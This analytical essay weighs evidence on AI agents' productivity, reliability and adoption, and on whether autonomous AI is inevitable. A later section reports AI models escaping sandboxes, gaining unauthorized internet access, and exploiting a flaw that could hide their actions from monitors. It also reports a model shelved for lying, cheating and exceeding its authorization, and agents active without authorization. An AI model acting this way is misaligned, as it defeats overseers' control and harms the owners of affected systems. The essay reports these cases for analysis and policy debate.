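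The other figure is a forecast by the research firm Gartner, which predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate control of risks. Gartner published it alongside a poll of 3,412 people who attended one of its webinars that January. The poll measured how much their organisations had invested in agents, not cancellations, so the 40% is a judgement by Gartner's analysts.

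Nobody can check Gartner's cancellation forecast until the end of 2027, and even then the cancellations would be hard to interpret without knowing how often companies cancel other new technology projects. Salesforce dropped most of its agents but still uses agents in every department. Gartner also expects the use of agents to grow. According to News Anyway, it predicts that by 2028 agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously and a third of business software will include them. Citing only the cancellations as evidence that agents will fail leaves out this predicted growth.

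### Soaring sales, little change

AI companies' sales growth is evidence to the contrary. Anthropic announced that its annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. OpenAI's reached about $10 billion in June 2025, nearly twice the level of six months earlier. Both figures have grown a great deal since. Ramp's data show Anthropic gaining business customers much faster from early 2026, until it overtook OpenAI as the AI provider with the most paying business customers, according to the St. Louis Fed.

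This growth is compatible with little change at most firms because a few customers spend far more than the rest. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer's Claude Code bill reached $856 a month. A firm with 100 such developers would spend $85,600 a month, as much as 856 small businesses paying $100 each, but would count as one firm in the Census survey. Among the Goldman Sachs graduates who used AI, 73% either used free tools or spent less than $100 a month.

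Revenue can also rise without any new customers. Michael Chui of McKinsey says the price per token has fallen, but companies' token use has grown even faster, especially for coding agents and difficult reasoning. An agent that reads a whole codebase, runs tests and tries again uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. Some of the money comes out of other budgets. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their companies had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. Revenue also includes consumer subscriptions, which have nothing to do with how companies organise their work.

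Sales are therefore good evidence that people and companies want AI, including agents. They are weaker evidence of delegation, because a company pays for an agent's tokens whether or not a person checks every result. They don't show that customers profit, because customers pay long before they know whether the tool was worth the money. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their company's use of AI, although 60% expected their companies to spend more on it over the next year. According to Sostav, 39% of organisations in the TCS survey were still assessing whether the results justified the cost of computing.

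### Effects on profit and productivity

In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents attributed some of their company's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same as in 2025. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to it and described its value as significant, also unchanged. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. They may have overestimated their gains, as the developers METR studied did, or the time they saved may have gone into work that brought in no extra money, such as code waiting for review.

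Nearly three quarters of the most successful 6% of companies had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But that group contains only 92 respondents, and well-managed companies may be better both at redesigning work and at making money. Two other results also leave the cause unclear. The Census working paper found that firms using AI more broadly performed better commercially. In the November PYMNTS study, 24% of the companies that used AI most had revenue growth above 15%, compared with 12% of those that used it least. PYMNTS describes this as a connection rather than a cause.

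*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected productivity or employment over the previous three years. Most companies did not yet have agents at scale when the survey was done, and useful agents did not exist for much of the three-year period. The survey also relies on executives' impressions, and a 1% gain would be hard to notice in a firm whose sales vary by more than that each year. The result makes a large effect from AI assistants unlikely at most of these firms, but it doesn't show what effect agents will have.

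The same executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, while increasing output by 0.8% and cutting jobs by 0.7%. About half of the productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people. This forecast is modest compared with predictions that AI will replace most workers.

Companies have been good at forecasting whether they will use AI, at least over six months. A paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, summarised by TechInformed, compared firms' expectations with what they later did. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. In 2023 firms had been too optimistic, expecting use to grow by more than a quarter when it grew by 14%. More recently they have been slightly too cautious. Between December 2025 and May 2026,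 between 20% and 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and 25% were using it by the start of November.

Companies have been worse at forecasting AI's effects than their own use of it. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Of the leaders Deloitte surveyed, 61% expect most of their agents to be largely autonomous within four years, with people mainly overseeing them. Companies' good record on predicting whether they will use AI gives little reason to trust this forecast, which is about delegation and extends eight times as far ahead as the Census question.

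## Do these findings point to a ceiling or to a lag?

Most of the findings look more like a lag than a ceiling. The evidence for a lag is strongest for the length of the tasks agents can finish, which has grown with successive generations of models. It is weakest for companies' use of AI, because almost nobody has collected data that could distinguish a lag from a ceiling. The best evidence for a ceiling is that agents have hardly improved at identifying which of their answers are wrong.

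### Three tests

If the shop's agent keeps getting refund bugs wrong, the shop could switch to a newer model. It could keep the old one for another six months while the programmer learns which bugs to give it and what to put in its instructions. Or it could change the work around the agent by writing down the refund rules and building a test for each. If any of these gets the agent to fix refund bugs reliably, the problem was a lag. If none does, and several more generations of models make no difference, a ceiling becomes the better explanation.

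The table applies the same tests to the evidence in earlier sections.

| Finding | Does the gap shrink with newer models? | With experience? | With reorganised work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI slowed expert developers | Probably: 19% slower became 18% faster among those who returned to METR's study | Unclear: no improvement during the first trial, but growing gains at one company | No controlled data |
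| Agents fail at long tasks | Yes for length, much less for consistency | No data | No controlled data |
| Extra code yields few extra releases | No clear sign: agents raised releases more than autocomplete did, but raised code far more | Unclear: early Claude Code users' gains fell, then rose after a new model came out | One company merged far more code after automating review, but its finished features went uncounted |
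| Companies delegate little | Use is rising as models improve, but the cause is unknown | More pilots have become large deployments, with no rise in the share of firms reporting profit | Successful firms redesigned more work, but may have been better run anyway |

Firms and developers gain experience while the models improve, so most of these studies can't separate the effect of experience from that of better models. Two comparisons isolate the model's effect. In METR's pilot on a single task, people worked much faster with Fable 5 than with an older model, whereas Hua found that access to Fable barely changed how much work developers merged in ordinary projects. Both results make sense if a better model speeds up coding a lot and the work after it very little.

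There is less evidence about the effect of users' experience with agents. METR's time horizons measure how agents perform on a fixed set of tasks, not whether users get better at choosing and describing tasks for them. That skill could matter a great deal, but only if agents fail in patterns regular enough for users to learn, and Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in every model they tested.

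Nobody has randomly assigned companies to redesign their work around agents, so the evidence on reorganisation comes from firms that chose to do so. This is the biggest gap in the data, because several arguments for a lag depend on what happens after a redesign.

### A ceiling in the models

In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun argued that neither making language models larger nor training them by reward would be enough to reach human-level intelligence. In his view, an agent needs a world model, a component that predicts the results of its possible actions, so that it can compare plans before acting. A model trained to predict text learns about consequences mainly from descriptions of them. On this view, the shop's agent may have learned a great deal about refunds in general and still not predict that its edit will pay some customers twice.

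The growth of time horizons is strong evidence against LeCun's argument about compounding errors. A narrower version of his argument has held up better, because Hamilton's *k*, which describes how the risk of failure varies with task length, has barely changed. This may be because newer models are no better at recovering from mistakes.

One possible cause is that an agent's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while it works. The agent rereads a growing record of what it has done, whereas a person two weeks into a project has learned the project. If this is the cause, larger models of the same kind would keep making fewer mistakes but would still recover badly from them. But nobody has established that it is, and *k* may partly reflect METR's mixture of tasks.

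Marcus concedes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview is much better at coding than earlier models, but he doubts that the gains will spread. He thinks the techniques behind them work best in coding and mathematics, where formal verification can check by strict logical rules whether an answer is correct. He adds that nobody has data at 95% or 99% success and that the curves may not continue.

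METR's own results give him some support, since the horizons it measured were far shorter for reading a computer screen than for software. The strongest evidence against him is the sixfold rise in the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which includes architecture and video animation projects that formal verification can't check. The missing data at 99% don't favour a ceiling either, because nobody can show that the 99% horizon has stopped growing without measuring it.

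LeCun and Marcus both describe a ceiling on current methods. LeCun proposes replacing language models with a different design, and Marcus wants to combine them with symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit rules and logic. Neither makes the much stronger claim that machines can never do the work. People already do it with physical brains, so anyone defending that claim would have to explain what brains can do that no machine could.

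A ceiling on current methods would delay autonomous AI until someone finds better ones, which might take two years or fifty. Barnett and colleagues could accept this and still claim that autonomous AI will arrive. The length of the delay is most of what matters to a company deciding whether to reorganise around agents, or to a government deciding whether it has time to write rules for them.

It is also hard to say when additions to a current method make it a new one. Developers have already added reinforcement learning, tools and automatic checkers to text prediction, and Marcus counts formal verification as a success for symbolic AI. If every useful addition counts as a new method, the claim that language models alone will stop improving can't be proved wrong, because nobody uses them alone any more. The claim would be easier to test if its proponents named a measurement, such as how well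 models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones on GAIA, and predicted that scores would stay flat through several more generations.

Rabanser and colleagues regard only two of their twelve reliability metrics as even tentatively solved. They leave open whether general methods, such as reinforcement learning, will improve the rest together or whether each will need painstaking work of its own. If general methods are enough, the reliability gap is an ordinary lag. If they aren't, progress depends on how much effort developers put into fixing each kind of failure, and they may do little where it doesn't raise benchmark scores.

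### Slow diffusion, however good the models are

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the Princeton reliability study, make an argument for a lag that would hold even if the models had no ceiling. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between improving AI methods, building products with them, and spreading those products through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the slowest because people, organisations and laws have to change. Rabanser and colleagues place reliability at the product stage, so solving it would still leave the human and organisational obstacles.

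People who argue for a lag cite electricity as their main precedent. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from a central shaft, and many owners first used electricity to turn the same shaft, which saved little. The large gains came about forty years after the first central power stations, when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the building around the flow of materials.

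This position implies that reorganising the work will narrow the adoption gap, while better models alone won't narrow it much. Deloitte's survey fits this well, since the most common obstacle to scaling agents was scattered data rather than unreliable models.

Large firms have lately scaled up agents quickly, which fits that explanation less well. Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that new technologies usually have to become useful enough to be worth buying, and then raise productivity quickly wherever they apply. He cites historical studies of electrification and of computer-controlled machines. If he is right, slow uptake so far is weak evidence of how fast uptake will be once agents pass that threshold, and an average across all firms would hide a rapid change in one kind of work.

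Smith and the two Princeton researchers could both be right, because software teams can change rapidly while other workplaces change slowly. They would disagree more about whether agents can do the reorganising. An agent that could interview the shop's manager about refunds, write down the rules and connect the order system would remove an obstacle to its own use, and better models would then speed up diffusion. It couldn't settle who is liable for a wrong refund or persuade an auditor to accept its records. No study has measured how much of the delay comes from obstacles that agents could remove and how much from those they couldn't.

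### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* why a useful new technology can make firms look less productive at first. To get much out of it, a firm has to invest in what economists call intangible capital, such as new procedures, trained staff and reorganised data, which doesn't appear in its accounts as an asset. The cost shows up immediately, while the benefit comes later.

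Suppose ten people at the shop process 1,000 orders a month. For a year, two of them stop processing orders to record the refund rules and connect the systems that an agent will need. The other eight handle 800 orders a month, and measured productivity falls by 20% because the preparation isn't counted as output. The next year, all ten go back to processing orders, the agent takes the routine ones, and the monthly total rises to 1,300. Measured productivity is 30% above where it started. Some of that gain is a return on the year of preparation, which the accounts never recorded as an investment, so the figure overstates the improvement.

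For a whole economy, the size of the error in one year is roughly

true productivity growth − measured growth ≈ *a* · *u* − *b* · *v*

Here *a* is investment in intangibles as a share of output, and *u* is the growth rate of that investment. *b* is the share of income earned by existing intangible capital, and *v* is the growth rate of that capital stock. Early on there is little of this capital, so the investment term dominates. If *a* is 4% and investment is growing by 50% a year, while *b* is 1% and the stock is growing by 40%, measured growth is 1.6 percentage points too low. Later the investment levels off, so *u* is zero. If *b* is then 6% and the stock is still growing by 10% a year, measured growth is 0.6 points too high. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape.

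Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the intangibles that go with computer hardware and software would have put US total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The effect of uncounted intangibles can therefore be large, at least for computers. Kristina McElheran, Brynjolfsson and others found that adopting AI at first lowered productivity at American manufacturers, most of all at older firms. Those data mostly predate language models, and nobody has yet traced a full J-curve, in which productivity falls and then rises, for agents.

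A J-curve would explain why spending on AI has risen sharply while the share of McKinsey's respondents reporting any effect on earnings stayed flat. It doesn't explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, because those developers weren't building anything for later use.

The J-curve theory is also weak evidence for a lag because it can be used to excuse any disappointing result indefinitely. Money spent on a failed project produces the same productivity dip as money spent on a good one. To support a lag, the theory has to make a prediction that could turn out false, such as that firms that redesigned their work around agents in 2025 and 2026 will pull ahead of similar firms within a few years. Productivity gains would still be weak evidence about delegation, since in the theory they come from people working differently with the technology, whether or not they let it act alone.

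### Fifteen minutes at OpenAI

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) may be the strongest empirical case that benchmarks mislead. It uses figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how the company's researchers work with agents. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of the year, and the July figure was close to those of earlier months.

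Benchmarks implied far longer horizons. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into its Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR's horizons have roughly doubled with every five-point gain on that index. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol should have an 80% horizon of about four hours, and GPT-6 Astra should have one of 11 hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest, but he warns that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable and that he could be wrong.

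Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and somebody who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. In his later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam allows for this but finds bigger gaps. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, and says the index implies horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Even if the full factor of ten applied, a gap of three or four times would remain.

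Missing context could explain some of the rest. *Where’s my ten minute AGI?*, an essay about METR's original study, points out that the study's tasks rarely need information from outside the task, whereas real work usually does.

The flat trend matters more than the level for deciding between a ceiling and a lag. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty, which seems to contradict Naam. Both can be true, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length.

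Suppose a share *q* of tasks fails however good the agent is, because the request was vague or a tool was broken. With a constant hazard on the rest,

success = (1 − *q*) · 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's half-life. If *q* is zero, the 80% horizon is 0.32*h*. If *q* is 10%, it falls to 0.17*h*. Now let a new model double the half-life while staff, encouraged by the improvement, hand over vaguer requests and *q* rises to 15%. The 80% horizon is then 0.09 times the new half-life, or 0.17 times the old one, exactly where it was. The agent has become much more capable and the chart is flat.

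It is unclear whether that happened at OpenAI. Naam adjusted his later figures for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for tool errors, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But OpenAI's horizon grew between June and October, and any growth is evidence against a ceiling. Naam doesn't claim there is a ceiling, and he expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point. His data are better evidence for a lag, one longer than the benchmarks suggest. They are also directly relevant to delegation, because managers have to care about vague requests too.

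### A lag that may be ending

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025, in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Two of the group's members, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasters' minds again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers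 than only the best human ones. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Several of their methods extend recent trends. Extending the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic's models lead gives late 2027, and extending the trend in employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that matched METR's estimate for November, gives a median date of February 2027, partly because it assumes that each gain in automation speeds up the next.

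The underlying estimate is shaky, though. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup of 1.7 or more by November less than a 4% chance, so either the model or the estimate may be wrong. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, with AI still causing 80% of the acceleration, the speedup due to AI would be about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

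METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to The Indian Express, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, accept that AI has progressed faster but find that each further step has taken more resources. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics because a machine can check the results and practise endlessly. He therefore thinks AI could go from poor to superhuman at it within a few years.

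Patel and Marcus both assume that AI improves fastest where a machine can check the answer, but they disagree about whether AI research is that kind of work. The rejected conference papers that agents wrote suggest that much of it isn't, since no program could have graded them. But improvements in the efficiency of training a model can be measured numerically.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Even for people who expect a short lag, the date depends on a few months of data from a single company. These forecasts don't cover how quickly a bank or a shop would hand over its work to AI.

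### How sceptical forecasts have fared

Forecasters who expected slow progress in AI have a poor record of predicting what models can do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions with outcomes after 38 of the short-term questions had resolved. Participants had underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters, people chosen for their strong records on other questions, had underestimated it most. Language models scored much higher than expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general academic knowledge and comprehension of long passages.

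The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. Its 2026 review, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, repeats the warning about past underestimates and reports low median forecasts for new benchmarks. But the panel is far from unanimous, with a quarter of its superforecasters expecting at least 60% accuracy by 2030 on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming.

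One forecast already looks too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and only one had been solved. In 2026 OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof that settles another, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. An early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but experts who had expected it would have given a much higher probability.

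Even so, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the median expert on the panel put artificial general intelligence at 2050 and the median superforecaster put it at 2047. Those dates assume that it arrives before 2100, and they use a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Given forecasters' past errors on benchmarks, the true date is more likely to be earlier than later, though those errors don't show how large the correction should be.

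Forecasts about AI's effects have tended to be too high. In a survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, respondents' forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue, but they overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Altman's prediction that agents might join the workforce in 2025 was early at best, and McKinsey's respondents expected far more job cuts than followed. A lag would produce this pattern, with models ahead of expectations and workplaces behind them, though the evidence covers only a few years. Few forecasts about delegation can be checked yet, and the one by Deloitte's respondents can't be checked until about 2030.

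## If the gap closes, does autonomy become inevitable?

Closing the gap would not by itself make autonomy inevitable. The gap affects when agents will be able to do the work, but autonomy is inevitable only if nobody could then choose to keep people in charge of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training in 2026, so such choices are possible. But they did so only for weeks, mostly to fix problems or improve security.

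### From "able" to "inevitable"

Even if the gap closes, autonomy is inevitable only if companies want agents to act unsupervised once the agents can, and nobody who objects can stop the companies. The second condition depends on politics and competition, so no trial or benchmark can establish it.

The shop's refunds show why the ceiling question doesn't settle the matter either way. Let *e* be the share of refunds that an agent gets wrong, *L* the cost of one wrong refund, and *c* the cost of having a person check one. If checks catch every mistake, the shop saves money by dropping them when

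*e* · *L* < *c*

Suppose a shop's agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, a wrong refund costs $30, and having a person check a refund costs $2. The expected loss is $1.50 per unchecked refund, so the shop saves money by letting the agent work alone, even if no later model improves on 5%. Suppose instead that a new model gets only 0.5% wrong, but a regulator fines the shop $1,000 for each wrong refund that no person approved. The expected loss is then about $5 per unchecked refund, so the shop saves money by checking, even though the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes.

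Better agents lower *e*, which makes it worth dropping the checks on more kinds of work. But courts, insurers and legislators influence *L*, and they can also require a check outright. Barnett and colleagues would probably reply that a country with strict rules will lose business to one without them. That may be true, but an agent's error rate is no evidence for a claim about competition between countries.

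### Demand without proof

Weak measured gains should reduce the economic incentive for autonomy. If agents add only a few percent to finished output, a company loses little by waiting, and a government that restricts them gives up little growth. But weak gains also make restricting agents seem less necessary.

But most developers in METR's first trial kept using a tool that had slowed them down, and some later refused to work without AI, so people can adopt AI before it is proven to help. This supports the adoption claim more than the delegation claim, because the developers who kept their tools were reading and correcting the AI's code, and people can depend on an assistant without wanting it to act alone. However, people can stop supervising AI without proof that this is safe, as happened at the company that doubled its pull requests.

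The incentive to grant autonomy also varies between firms. The largest claimed productivity gains come from inside AI companies, whose staff decide how much of the next model's development to leave to the current one. Small average gains at ordinary firms are little evidence of what those companies will choose.

### What the companies held back

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, first in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the pause in deployment-focused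 training lasted two weeks and that the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses, and it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

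Outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

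OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September bears most directly on autonomy. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) says the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users about the work it had done. An agent's unreliability delayed a more autonomous product, as sceptics would expect. But the delay was short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, nearly two months later and days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

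Anthropic has delayed its next model, though no incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first main training stage, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei, the CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

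Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh in *AI* (2026), citing Reuters. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced all this. One day's share price is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company. The delay did not stop new releases either. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, says Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier that month.

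These decisions are good evidence that companies can choose when to train and release a model, even while competing hard. But no company had to choose whether to give up a dependable agent because it was too autonomous, so the decisions are weak evidence that one would. The wait between models comes closest to that choice. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei says the wait is meant to keep people "in the loop of AI development", a limit on delegation that could apply even to a model that worked well.

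OpenAI wants both autonomy and limits on it. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with ways for people to stay in the loop as AI improves AI. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

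### Infeasible or undesirable?

In January Amodei called the arrival of very powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By November he was emphasising, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the size of the risks depends on the choices of developers and societies. The two statements are compatible if powerful AI is bound to arrive but people can decide how it is built and used, including how much it does without supervision.

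Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Only the claim that it is infeasible supports inevitability. If stopping is feasible but undesirable, people could still do it, though he would advise against it. His reasons are AI's benefits, his belief that it can be built safely, and the risk that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first.

The blogger Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the worry about authoritarian states seems to apply to a pause by the United States or Anthropic alone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes he would not. If Zvi is right about that, Amodei's case against stopping depends partly on a judgement about what is worth having, and inevitability would not support that judgement.

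### Would others carry on?

The US government has refused to slow AI down. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) wrote in September that President Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation. She thought significant legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. Alberto concluded in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the slowdown would not happen, and reported that China's state-run Global Times had dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Trump still held his position on 19 November, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

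This refusal is close to decisive if restraint by one side changes nothing, as the last step in the case for inevitability assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to doubt that assumption. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese labs could not follow American work so closely. The larger figure draws on an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top US labs have about 16 times as much computing power, which past trends suggest would give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese labs recover about half of that lead through distillation, or training a model on another model's output. They can also buy the same training data later for much less, and use methods that American labs have already tested.

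If American labs withheld new models for another six months, Chinese labs would have less to learn from, and the true gap between them might hardly change. According to ChinaTalk's analysis, limits on computing power or on the use of AI in AI research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

Estimates of what Chinese labs gain from American work rest on little evidence, and the effect may be shrinking. Anthropic says that new defences have cut the data that others harvest from its models by 90% to 99%. If those defences last, Chinese labs will fall behind sooner, but an American slowdown would slow them less. Chinese labs also seem closest to American ones in agentic coding, the ability that matters most for automating AI research. The argument also has little bearing on rivals within the United States, where a company that slows down alone can lose its lead to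 a competitor a few months behind it.

Governments may find it easier to limit what AI does than how fast it improves. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, so it is weak evidence of what either army will do. But the two main rivals could accept this limit on delegation without slowing their research. Elon Musk drew a similar distinction in September, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from public use.

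American politics may also change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, since some want to go much further than Amodei. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. The ban would need Trump's signature or a veto override, so it is unlikely to become law soon. Voluntary commitments have limits too. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators in, but Zvi reports that neither has provided the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

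### What a delay is worth

Amodei says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act as agents in any coherent way, so researchers could learn little from them about how agents go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two would be valuable now because current models show these problems and researchers can work on them.

The delay that unreliability causes helps people who favour less autonomous systems only if they use it. While agents fail unpredictably, Gwern's exception for agents that are "considerably worse" still holds for much work, so companies that sell closely supervised tools can compete on quality. Companies can also build approval systems and keep records of what agents do. Courts and legislators can decide who is liable for an agent's mistakes and which decisions require a person. They are likely to meet less resistance now than after companies have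 reorganised around unsupervised agents.

If a law takes two years to pass, the gap could easily close first. Suppose a bank would let an agent work alone only if its 99% horizon were ten times as long as it is now. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or 13 months if horizons double every four months and 23 months if they double every seven. This assumes that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, which nobody has been able to check.

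Opponents of autonomy also can't extend the delay caused by unreliable agents. A government can renew a moratorium, but developers are spending heavily to make agents more reliable and will release better ones once they have them. Meanwhile, agents can take over more work inside AI companies, where staff can correct them, long before a bank would trust them. Delay also causes harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and anyone who wants to slow AI has to weigh losses like that against the risks.

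### Unreliable agents can still do harm

An agent's unreliability protects people only where someone decides whether to trust it. A customer who needs dependable results can reject an agent that usually fails, but the owner of a computer system has to stop every attempt to break in. If an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of getting in at least once in 100 independent attempts.

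Agents can do harm without being reliable, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm, no better behaved but more capable, could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is arguing for a slowdown, but his forecast assumes only that agents become more capable, not that they become reliable.

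People may also rely on agents before they should. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders could depend on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He expects mistakes that cost lives to continue until a catastrophe forces a change. In war, speed can matter so much that people accept error rates they would reject in accounting.

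Someone who objects to unsupervised agents only because they make mistakes has no objection left once the mistakes become rare. Other reasons for human control would still apply if agents became reliable. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and he was concerned about systems far more capable than humans, not faulty ones. Similarly, a rule that a named person must approve a large loan or a military strike can be justified by the need to hold somebody responsible, however rarely the agent is wrong.
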